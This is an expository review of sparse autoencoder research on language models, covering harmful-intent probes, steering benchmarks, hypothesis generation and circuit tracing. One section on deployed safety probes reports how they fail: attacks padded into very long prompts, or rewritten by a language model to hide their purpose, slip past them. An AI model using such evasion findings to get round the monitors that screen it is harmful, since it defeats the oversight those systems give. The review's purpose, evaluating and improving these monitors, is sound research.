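Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained probes for a single task that mattered to them, detecting prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*). They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, including harmful requests disguised in ways the probes had not seen and harmless tasks that contained alarming text. A probe that had learned only surface features of the training prompts should have failed this test.

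A dense linear probe on Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single latent could not fit the training set. Probes with about 20 latents fit it and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but were clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They suspected that their dictionary lacked features for conversation, so they trained it further on chat data, which closed only about half of the gap.

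Another experiment separates the effect of sparsity from that of lost information. The researchers trained a dense probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions, with no limit on how many latents could contribute. It scored only 0.002 below the ordinary dense probe on familiar prompts, but 0.048 below it on unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder had therefore discarded, or made harder to use, information that mattered mainly for generalisation.

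Smith and colleagues consider several possible reasons why the sparse probes failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. If it is, the dictionary may have learned those concepts badly or missed some of them. The dictionary may also represent accidental clues as cleanly as real ones, in which case a sparse probe would be no more likely to use the real ones. They guess that several of these explanations are true.

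The autoencoder did help the team clean the data. An early version of the harmless set contained questions, while the harmful set contained only instructions. The team noticed this because a latent for question marks separated the two sets so well, and they removed this and other accidental differences before the main experiment. The dense probe benefited from the cleaning too, so its near-perfect score is partly due to the autoencoder.

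The DeepMind team then gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They described the probing result as disheartening but not sufficient on its own, and also cited the 113-dataset study, other groups' failures to beat baselines at removing knowledge and at steering, and the shortage of convincing successes. Simple supervised methods also did better on AxBench, a benchmark for both detection and steering. The team planned to work instead on comparing models, on models deliberately trained to deceive, and on models that reason at length before answering. They kept autoencoders as a tool, especially for exploring puzzling behaviour, and did not say that others should stop working on them. The two probing studies were not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. But both researchers had also helped to develop new autoencoder designs, so they had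 no obvious reason to want a negative result.

### Whether the test was about autoencoders

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that the experiment didn't test the claim the team drew conclusions about. Even if an autoencoder split activations perfectly into understandable parts, a classifier limited to a few of those parts might not generalise better than a dense one. In his view, the experiment shows that classifiers don't benefit much from relying on a few sensible concepts, which would count against interpretability in general as a way to build classifiers. A member of the DeepMind team answered that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggests that the dictionary failed to find the right concepts.

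Marks is right about the sparse probes, because a dictionary could be perfect and still need 200 latents to express harmful intent as a particular group of labellers understood it. But his reply doesn't cover the probe on reconstructions. That probe could use every latent and still generalised worse, so its result is evidence about the autoencoder itself.

He also proposed a fairer test, in which someone reads the latents' descriptions and excludes those that look irrelevant. Kantamneni and colleagues had already tried something similar on two tasks with unfamiliar test texts. They had a language model rank eight latents by relevance and kept only the top one. This raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than it had fallen when the texts changed from familiar to unfamiliar. One task was to detect "living room" in French. Excluding the other latents helped a little there, but it could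 not make the relevant latent fire on the French phrase.

### Better dictionaries

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, blame the dictionaries and think sparse codes should in principle beat linear probes. Suppose a model represents a million concepts and 100 of them are active at once. Ignoring constant factors, a suitable nonlinear method needs about 100 × ln(1,000,000/100) ≈ 920 dimensions to recover them, while a linear method needs about 20,000. A typical activation has 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for the nonlinear method but not the linear one. The omitted constants could change both figures substantially, so the figures show how the requirements grow but don't establish the actual limits.

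The researchers tested this on artificial data with known concepts, using combinations of concepts that they had left out of the training data. Instead of an encoder, they used FISTA, an algorithm that computes a sparse code for each activation separately through many small corrections. With the true directions, classifiers on these codes were about 97% accurate on the new combinations, whether the data had 50 concepts or 10,000. When the method also had to learn the directions, it was 92% accurate with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe, but with more concepts it was less accurate than the probe. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage at any size. Replacing their encoders with FISTA didn't help, because they had learned the wrong directions. Korznikov and colleagues also found that sparse autoencoders learned the wrong directions on artificial data.

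On eight text-classification datasets with activations from Gemma 2 2B, the new method averaged 95.79% accuracy, compared with 95.62% for a dense probe and 94.63% for a TopK autoencoder. The 0.17-point lead over the dense probe hardly justifies learning a dictionary if one only wants a detector. These datasets also don't withhold combinations of concepts, so nobody has yet shown the theoretical advantage in real text.

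### Probes in deployed systems

Companies now use probes to monitor what people ask their models to do. Running a probe takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the development of probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work led to probes in Google's public Gemini service. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a linear probe on raw activations screens all conversations and passes suspicious ones to a check that uses more computation.

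Dense probes were less robust than the harmful-intent study suggested. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on some with close to a million tokens. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks in these long prompts, because the harmless tokens far outnumbered the harmful ones. If 100 harmful tokens score +10 each and the other 899,900 tokens score −1, the average is still about −1. The researchers' preferred probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result. It missed only 3% of these attacks, but 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten to hide their purpose.

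They also compared the probes with language models that read and judged each prompt. On a combined error measure that penalised false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, the averaging probe scored 6.2%, the preferred probe 2.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.0%. The preferred probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the probe decided the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the uncertain 8%, the error was lower than for either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Both companies' systems show that dense probes are useful, but neither report compares them with autoencoder probes, so they don't show which kind is the better choice.

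The best evidence for autoencoder probes comes from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a filter that detects names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese company. For privacy reasons, the engineers could train the filter only on synthetic messages, but it had to work on real ones in English and Japanese. They tried several classifiers on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and on autoencoder latents. The best autoencoder probe found more of the personal data in real messages than any dense probe did, including attention probes, and Rakuten deployed it.

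Goodfire's engineers were surprised by this and offer some explanations. The change from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the changes in earlier studies. Goodfire's dictionary had only eight latents for each number in the activation, while others often have 32, so its features may have split less. The engineers also classified single tokens instead of whole prompts, and much of their text was Japanese. In a comparison on synthetic data, dense probes did better when all the text was English.

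The choice of classifier may also have contributed. The winning probe was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each split on one number at a time. This suits latents better than the arbitrary coordinates of an activation. An attention probe on latents did worse than the random forest, so the latents alone don't account for the win. A small language model fine-tuned for the task matched the autoencoder probe at finding the exact boundaries of each item and beat it when partial matches counted. Goodfire argues that one dictionary can serve many detectors, and that adding another detector takes fewer resources than fine-tuning another model. Dense probes on the same activations take just as few resources to add and need no dictionary, so Goodfire's argument depends on whether the autoencoder probe's advantage on real messages holds for other tasks.

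## Steering a model towards a concept chosen in advance

Steering a model towards a concept, such as medical diagnosis, means editing its activations while it generates text. Prompting the model or fine-tuning it on examples can also make it bring up the concept, but steering changes neither the prompt nor the weights. The direction for the edit can come from labelled examples or from a sparse autoencoder. Steering is harder than detecting a concept, because a badly chosen direction also damages the rest of the text.

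### Adding a vector and clamping a latent

With a supervised concept vector v of length 1, the usual edit is the same at every token:

h′ = h + αv

The strength α needs tuning. If it is too small, the output does not change, and if it is too large, the model fails to follow the instruction or repeats itself.

Researchers can add an autoencoder's direction in the same way, or they can clamp a latent, which holds it at a chosen value whatever the text. To do this, they encode the activation and record the reconstruction error, e = h − ĥ(z). They then set latent f to α, decode the edited latents and add the error back:

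h′ = ĥ(z with z_f = α) + e

Leaving out e would delete everything the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. Because the decoder only adds up directions, the formula simplifies to

h′ = h + (α − z_f)d_f

In the earlier four-latent dictionary, the French medical token (3, 2) had a medicine latent of 2.5 and a reconstruction of (2.5, 1.5), which left an error of (0.5, 0.5). Clamping the medicine latent to 6 gives (6, 1.5) + (0.5, 0.5) = (6.5, 2), so the token moves 3.5 along the medicine direction and its French part stays the same. A token whose medicine latent was 0 would move by 6. Clamping sets the latent to the same value for every token, so the distance moved depends on where the latent started, whereas adding a fixed vector moves every token by the same amount.

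### How AxBench compares the methods

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The benchmark has 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. The concepts are Neuronpedia's descriptions of latents in those layers, such as "references to rental services and associated equipment". For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 training responses that incorporated the concept, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary responses. The detection tests also included hard negatives, which use a related word in another sense.

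To test steering, the researchers gave the model 10 general instructions per concept and tried 14 strengths. They chose the best strength on five instructions and scored it on the other five. GPT-4o-mini rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for whether it contained the concept, whether it related to the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

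Jørgensen and Hansen, who used the same ratings, give the example of a model steered towards alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. The ratings were 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so the score, which is their harmonic mean, was 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. A fluent answer with no mention of alcohol would get 0, 2 and 2. The ordinary average of those ratings is 1.33, but their harmonic mean is zero, because the reciprocal of a rating grows without limit as the rating approaches zero. A low average score across responses can therefore include some good ones. If 11% of responses scored 1.5 and the rest scored zero, the average would be 0.165.

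The table gives average results over the four layers. Full fine-tuning covers only the smaller model and 20 concepts per layer.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning a small edit to the activations) | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained to detect and to steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
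| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LAT (main direction of differences between examples) | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Main direction of variation among positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained only to steer | 0.912 | 0.026 |
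| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

For prompting, a language model judged the texts in the detection test and wrote an instruction to include the concept in the steering test.

The autoencoder's low detection score comes mostly from choosing latents by their descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose a latent instead, the average rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionary often contained a good detector with a different description. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, so the detection half of AxBench is a weak test of what activations add.

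Good detectors were often poor at steering. The linear probe was almost the best detector but steered worse than the autoencoder, as one would expect if a detector's weights also cancel unrelated variation. Choosing a latent by its detection score didn't improve steering. Difference of means beat the autoencoder in 58.7% of comparisons on average, counting a tie as half a win, but in only 52.2% at the later layer of the 9B model. ReFT-r1, whose vector is trained both to detect the concept and to make the desired responses more likely, did much better. The vector trained only for the second goal came last.

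The benchmark favours sparse autoencoders by taking every concept from the dictionary's own descriptions, since a user's concept may have no latent at all. It also favours the supervised methods, because they learned from responses that insert a concept into an unrelated answer, which is what the test rewards, and the same language model wrote those responses and judged the results. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic descriptions lean towards single words and miss concepts that are more abstract.

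The steering method added the latent's direction to the model's activations. Clamping the latent instead averaged 0.088, about half as much as addition, but came close to addition at the later layer of the 9B model (0.120 against 0.140).

### Choosing latents by their effect

Because the texts that trigger a latent don't always show its effect on the output, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, score each latent twice, using the 20 tokens that its direction promotes most according to the model's output weights. The input score is the share of the latent's strongest triggering tokens that are among those 20. The output score comes from amplifying the latent on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and finding which of the 20 now ranks highest:

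output score = P(with the latent amplified) − P(without), where P = (1 − r/|V|)·p

Here r is that token's rank among the |V| tokens in the vocabulary and p is its probability. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, the first factor is above 0.999 even at rank 100, so for any highly ranked token the score nearly equals the change in probability.

One latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 fired on forms of "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from the word "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of zero, and when steered with it, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. High input scores were common in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third, and few latents had both.

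Arad and colleagues then dropped latents with low output scores and repeated the AxBench steering test on the 9B model. The table compares their results with those Wu and colleagues reported.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
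| Autoencoder, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as reported in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as reported in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as reported in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They describe the gain as two- to threefold, but much of it appeared before any filtering. The strictest filter multiplied the score from their own unfiltered run by 1.9 at layer 20 and by only 1.2 at layer 31. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain why their unfiltered scores were higher than the original scores. Either might have raised the supervised methods' scores too, but they did not rerun those methods.

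The filter also restricts the autoencoder's average to concepts whose latents passed, while the other averages cover all 500. A fair comparison would score ReFT-r1 and LoRA on the same concepts as the autoencoder. In a random sample of latents, a threshold of just 0.01 removed about 60%. Output scores are still an easy way to avoid latents that are unlikely to work, since each score takes one run of the model and no labelled text.

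Selection still matters when steering uses more latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that adding more of the top-ranked latents didn't consistently improve steering under any of the several ranking methods tested. Beyond some point, latents with little or harmful effect outweighed the useful ones.

### Changing the labels

Jørgensen and Hansen used the method described earlier to label latents with Stack Exchange tags, keeping the 50 best matches per forum. They clamped these latents in two layers of Gemma 2 9B. On several forums, the average score was about equal to the LoRA score from AxBench, but below prompting.

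In AxBench, Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength separately for every concept. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned it separately for each latent, but they mistakenly present this as a difference from AxBench, which they say used one strength for all concepts. AxBench used five instructions to choose among 14 strengths, while Jørgensen and Hansen used 15 at a time to choose among 20, so their choices should be less noisy. Both teams scored the chosen strength on other instructions, so neither simply reported the best result it had found.

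The choice of concepts matters more. AxBench sampled from thousands of descriptions, some of them obscure. Jørgensen and Hansen used only tags with a closely matching latent, such as "baseball" and "China". Prompting also scored higher on these tags than on Neuronpedia's descriptions, which suggests that the tags are easier concepts. LoRA would probably have scored higher on them too, but its score comes from AxBench's concepts. The claim that autoencoders match LoRA therefore relies on scores from different sets of concepts.

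Easier concepts don't explain the whole improvement. On the concept rating alone, steering nearly matched prompting, but making every concept equally easier would have left a larger gap between the two. The selected latents also steered better than random ones when both kept their old Neuronpedia descriptions, so the method was finding latents with stronger effects. The output-score filter contributed only modestly to this. The autoencoder's sparsity made little difference, and AxBench's results give no reason to attribute the improvement to clamping.

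Some of the low scores are the judge's mistakes. A model steered towards ornithology wrote that Walt Disney began life as a mousey-looking bird among finches and sparrows, and the judge scored it zero for the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen found several such cases, but a small trial with students gave no clear evidence that the judge is biased towards any steering method.

These results show that a dictionary contains some latents that steer well, but not that it contains one for the concept a user has in mind. Jørgensen and Hansen also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the available autoencoders. They describe steering as controlled damage to the model and say it is more useful for checking labels than in a product.

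### Cleaning a supervised vector with an autoencoder

A difference of means includes whatever else happened to differ between the two sets of examples. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, try to remove this noise. They find the k latents whose average activity differs most between positive and negative examples, set all the others to zero, decode, and add the reconstruction error back. They then fit a probe or a difference of means to the cleaned activations. For a difference of means, the result works out as

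v_clean = v − sum over dropped latents of (average on positives − average on negatives)·d

The method removes only latents with small differences, so it can filter out scattered noise but not an incidental difference that appears consistently. Suppose the medicine latent averages 2.5 higher on diagnosis texts, a latent for formal prose 1.0 higher, and a latent for French 0.1 higher. With k = 2, the method drops the French latent but keeps the one for formal prose along with the medicine latent.

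Zhao and colleagues tested six behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including sycophancy and refusal, with 50 questions each. They measured how much steering increased the share of responses that showed the desired behaviour. With the best of four values of k for each behaviour, cleaning the difference-of-means vector raised this increase by 4 to 10 percentage points on five behaviours and lowered it by 2 points on refusal. Each question counts for 2 points, so the largest gain is five questions. The best k was also chosen on the test questions, which favours the cleaned vectors.

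The comparison is fairer when k is fixed in advance. Averaged over the six behaviours, the ordinary difference of means raised the share by 19.7 points, and the cleaned versions raised it by 19.0 to 23.3 points, depending on k. Ordinary probes raised it by 17.3 points, and cleaned probes did worse at every k, raising it by 12.3 to 16.3 points. These results are weak evidence for cleaning the difference of means and evidence against cleaning probes.

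Another combination searches for an edit in the autoencoder's latent space. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) applies this to the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scale that runs from remembering facts to creating something new. On the "understand" level, the optimized sparse edit scored 0.950 on AxBench's scale, a similar optimization without the sparse latents scored 0.907, and a simple contrastive vector scored 0.752. About four fifths of the gain over the contrastive vector came from optimization, which does not need an autoencoder.

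### How far an activation has to move

Preliminary experiments from 2026 compared the two kinds of direction by measuring their effect on a model's activations instead of having a judge rate text. The researchers computed each contrastive direction as a difference of means, using 30 matched prompts per class, for English versus Mandarin, Python versus Haskell, and male versus female. They then rotated the activation at a prompt's last token in an early layer towards each direction, keeping its length constant, and measured how much the activations in the second-to-last layer changed.

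In Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B, contrastive directions caused a large change at much smaller angles than autoencoder directions did. The autoencoder directions mostly behaved like random ones, whether the researchers chose latents active on the prompt, active on the opposite class or at random. In Qwen, the share of Mandarin tokens in the output peaked at about 80% when the activation had turned about 20 degrees towards Mandarin.

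The researchers count this as evidence against the idea that autoencoders find the features a model computes with. But the comparison is not fully direct, because switching from English to Mandarin changes many things at once, while each latent was tested alone. A fairer test would use the combined direction of all the latents that distinguish the two languages. The experiments also edited early layers, where Arad and colleagues found that latents mostly track the input. The finding does suggest why a difference of means can steer a model with a weaker intervention, but it covers only three broad contrasts.

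### What steering shows about a label

Successful steering rules out a label that only correlates with a latent and has nothing to do with its effect. Jørgensen and Hansen go further and argue that it confirms the latent's true label, because steering tests a causal effect and doesn't depend on a particular collection of texts. But a label that is too narrow, like the one on the Golden Gate Bridge feature, can still pass, because the judge checks only whether the output contains the named concept. Asking the judge to choose between several related labels would be a better test.

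The effect of steering can also change with its strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a latent in Qwen3 1.7B that activated most strongly on disclaimers in which the model says it is an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Adding the latent's direction at a strength of 1,000 removed them all. At 500, the model wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. Steering with a latent in Gemma 2 2B produced a cleaner switch, to speaking as a collective "we".

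These edits are large compared with a typical activation on the prompts, which had a length of about 1,577, so the effects may reveal little about the latent's role in ordinary text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found no further coherent switches among the 50 top-ranked latents in Qwen. The model's text had already degraded at the strengths needed to change its style. Standard checks for loops and length did not detect this damage in some outputs whose vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal.

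Testing latents one at a time can miss a role they share. When researchers suppressed any one of three latents, labelled philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder, the model still wrote intact recipes and instructions for changing a tyre. When they suppressed all three, its sentences often had placeholders where the content should be. A strict detector flagged 7 of 72 outputs with all three suppressed, compared with 6 of 2,400 when random directions distorted the activations by the same amount. The damage therefore depended on which directions the researchers changed, and no one would have predicted it from any of the three labels.

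A failure to steer doesn't show that a label is wrong either. Steering with the latent for "primary" could not produce sensible text about anything primary, but "forms of the word primary" still describes well what makes the latent fire.

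## Finding unexpected concepts and covering the whole model

Detection and steering both start with a concept someone has already chosen, and simpler methods usually did better than sparse autoencoders at both. Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders are better suited to tasks where the goal is to find the concept. They call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have said in advance that it was the one to look for, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, an editor may know what surprise is but not know that headlines about surprise get more clicks.

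They argue that an autoencoder adds little when the concept is already known. A probe can use the whole activation, including information the autoencoder's reconstruction loses, and instruction-tuned models are good at bringing up a concept when a prompt asks for it. Unlike probing and prompting, an autoencoder provides a list of candidate concepts, and the list is short enough to search for latents that meet some criterion, such as predicting clicks.

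### Hypotheses about clicks, ratings and parties

One of the two main cases behind this argument is earlier work by the same five researchers. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduced HypotheSAEs, a method for finding what predicts an outcome in a collection of texts. They applied it to clicks on headlines from the website Upworthy, star ratings in Yelp restaurant reviews, and the speaker's party in US congressional speeches from 2005–07.

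An OpenAI embedding model turns each text into a vector of 1,536 numbers, and the researchers train small TopK autoencoders, with 288 to 4,096 latents, on these vectors. A regression with an L1 penalty then selects 20 latents that together predict the outcome. For each one, GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate it strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and writes a description, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked", that serves as the hypothesis.

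To test the hypotheses, GPT-4o-mini reads new texts and marks which descriptions each one fits. A regression on these marks shows how many of the 20 hypotheses still predict the outcome after correcting for multiple tests. The table compares these counts with those of three other methods.

| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
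| NLParam (a language model names the units of a network trained to predict the outcome) | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic (clusters the texts into topics) | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC (a language model proposes hypotheses from examples) | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

The advantage of HypotheSAEs is mainly the number of distinct findings. Together, its 20 hypotheses predicted clicks with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.66 for the best alternative, and HypoGeniC predicted Yelp ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs. But some of HypoGeniC's best hypotheses, such as disappointment with the overall dining experience, practically restate the rating, while HypotheSAEs found more specific complaints, including food poisoning and dishonest business practices. All 15 of its findings about headlines remained significant after Movva and colleagues controlled for five hypotheses that a language model had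 proposed in an earlier study.

A significant hypothesis can still be uninformative. The strongest sign of a Republican speech was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", but Republicans controlled both chambers at the time, so the phrase probably reflects who was managing the day's business. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses such cases by allowing any statistical model to select the latents. A researcher can then look for latents that predict party after controlling for other variables, such as the speaker's role.

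The same approach can compare language models by their outputs. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes this use, and its summary, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, gives the example that Grok 4 states its assumptions more carefully than other leading models. Peng and colleagues cite another comparison, which found a difference few people would have thought to test for. A larger version of the OLMo 2 model was better than a smaller one at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would".

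### Why an unreliable feature does less harm

A latent that misses a third of the headlines about surprise is a poor detector, but it can still work for hypothesis generation if the regression selects it and GPT-4o describes it correctly. The researchers can then test the description without the latent.

Movva and colleagues also prove a bound on how much the description can lose. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without some property, for an outcome between 0 and 1. Then

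S(description) ≥ S(latent) − (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(description doesn't fit), P(latent is silent))

Suppose a latent has an S of 0.3, its description has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.8, and the latent and the description each apply to 5% of texts. The description's S is then at least 0.3 − 0.2/0.95, or about 0.09.

The bound explains why accurate descriptions matter, but it is too loose to replace the test on new texts. When the researchers wrote ten descriptions for each of 20 Yelp latents, the best ones had a median F1 of 0.79. The lower of precision and recall can't exceed F1, so with an F1 of 0.79 the bound allows a loss of at least 0.21. That is more than the measured difference for 14 of the 15 significant headline hypotheses.

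Testing catches false leads, but it doesn't reveal concepts the method missed. A concept won't be tested if the dictionary has no latent for it, or if its latent is too unreliable for the regression to select. The test also doesn't show what causes the outcome. Upworthy showed readers different headlines for the same article at random, so the wording as a whole caused the difference in clicks, but nobody varied how surprising the headline was while keeping everything else the same.

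It also matters when the hypotheses are formed. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which proposes a framework for economists, uses an autoencoder trained on an outside collection of text, so the concepts exist before anyone looks at the outcome. The researcher then tests a very large number of them together.

### Planning a rhyme and adding two numbers

HypotheSAEs explains a collection of texts, and its latents don't have to match anything a language model uses. The other main case is explaining a model's own computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They replaced its MLP neurons with 30 million features from a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce what the MLPs compute. For each prompt, they drew a graph of how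 active features influenced one another and the output, removed the minor connections and grouped similar features by hand.

In one prompt, the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", and Haiku completed the second with "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. The researchers had expected the model to choose a word that rhymed and made sense only when it reached the end of the line. Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" changed the probability of the final word, but only when the researchers did this at the line break.

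Peng and colleagues describe a similar result for "36+59". One feature represented a units digit of 5, and another represented sums of roughly 40 plus roughly 50. If the rough estimate places the answer in the nineties, a units digit of 5 means it must be 95. A researcher starting from labelled concepts would probably have looked for the steps taught at school, such as carrying the one.

These are good examples of discovery, but Lindsey and colleagues chose them because they were successes. Their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems, and in the others, either the model didn't plan or the transcoder lacked the right feature.

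An unreliable feature does more harm here than in hypothesis generation. As Peng and colleagues point out, a "rabbit" feature that fired on all animals would have left it unclear whether Haiku had planned the rhyme. The check is also less independent, because the interventions used the same features that suggested the explanation. For some effects inside the model, the intervention method even guarantees agreement with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in Haiku's output. A probe trained to predict the final word from the activation at the line break would provide a separate check. *What's the plan?* (2026) also reports planning circuits in other models that are similar to those in Haiku, which provides some support.

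### Where the distinction is weaker

Peng and colleagues drew their distinction after most of the results were available, and some results don't fit it well. Rakuten's filter for personal data worked best with autoencoder latents, although its designers knew what they wanted to detect. Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes could uncover the same dataset faults as latents, though with more effort. Peng and colleagues accept that autoencoders may be useful for known concepts too. They also acknowledge that someone who cares mainly about tasks such as steering has little reason to change their mind.

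Many tasks also mix known and unknown concepts. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) starts with a known category, text written by AI, and looks for unknown signs of it. The signs it finds make strong classifiers, but they need checking on text from other sources. Earlier, a latent for full stops had appeared to detect ChatGPT only because of how the dataset was assembled.

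A more serious objection is that language models can propose concepts themselves. HypoGeniC and NLParam both work this way, and both did worse than HypotheSAEs, but the comparison wasn't entirely even. HypoGeniC used GPT-4o-mini to propose hypotheses, while HypotheSAEs used the stronger GPT-4o to write descriptions. Because of their cost, HypoGeniC and NLParam also learned from at most 20,000 texts, while HypotheSAEs learned from 114,000 speeches and 200,000 reviews. The difference in data doesn't explain the result for headlines, where all the methods had the same data and HypotheSAEs had its largest lead.

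Both GPT-4o models date from 2024, and newer systems do more than propose concepts from a few examples. The agent in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) keeps a bank of confirmed hypotheses to avoid repeating them, writes code to measure properties such as text length, and has a language model judge properties such as tone. Comparison with such an agent would test HypotheSAEs much harder, though HypotheSAEs would probably still be cheaper. On the speeches, it cost $1.29 and took 18 minutes, while HypoGeniC cost $11 and took almost ten hours. Comparing every autoencoder latent with the outcome takes almost no computation, whereas a language model has to reread the texts for each new hypothesis.

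### How complete a list of concepts is

One good latent is enough for a discovery. A global explanation needs a set of concepts that together account for what the model does. Yeh and colleagues introduced a measure of this in 2020, called concept completeness. They calculate a score for each concept, train a small network to turn these scores back into an activation, and let the rest of the model make its prediction:

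completeness = (accuracy from the concept scores − chance accuracy) / (accuracy of the original model − chance accuracy)

Suppose a model sorts news into four topics with 93% accuracy, but with only 80% accuracy when it has just the concept scores. Chance accuracy is 25%, so completeness is (80 − 25)/(93 − 25), or about 0.81. Someone with a list of probes for named concepts can use this calculation to check whether the list leaves out something the task needs. The result doesn't show what is missing, and it applies only to the task tested, so twenty concepts that are complete for sorting news could explain almost nothing about how the model writes a rhyme.

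### How much a dictionary covers

Explained variance is the usual measure for a dictionary, but it can be misleading because it counts variation the model doesn't use. Suppose one number in an activation has a variance of 100 and another has a variance of 1, but later layers use only the second. A dictionary that reproduced only the first would explain 99% of the variance but preserve nothing that later layers use.

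A second measure replaces the activations with their reconstructions and compares how well the model predicts text:

loss recovered = (loss with activations removed − loss with reconstructions) / (loss with activations removed − original loss)

If the three losses are 10, 2.4 and 2, the dictionary recovers 95% of the loss. Even a fairly poor reconstruction can score well on this measure, because removing a layer's activations does so much damage. Gao and colleagues' result for GPT-4, a drop to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, is easier to judge.

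The parts of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct may also matter, as they did for Anthropic's classifiers of harmful prompts. Lindsey and colleagues include these parts in their graphs as error nodes. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but they show how much of an explanation is missing. The replacement model also copies Haiku's attention patterns without explaining them, so part of the computation would remain unexplained even if there were no error nodes.

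Coverage is worst for rare concepts. By Templeton and colleagues' rule, a dictionary has a latent for a concept only if the concept's frequency exceeds about one over the number of living latents. A concept that appears once in 5 million tokens would therefore probably have no latent in their smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet but would have one in the largest. Covering a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about 83 times as many living latents as the largest dictionary had, or nearly 3 billion latents in total if 65% were still dead. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them.

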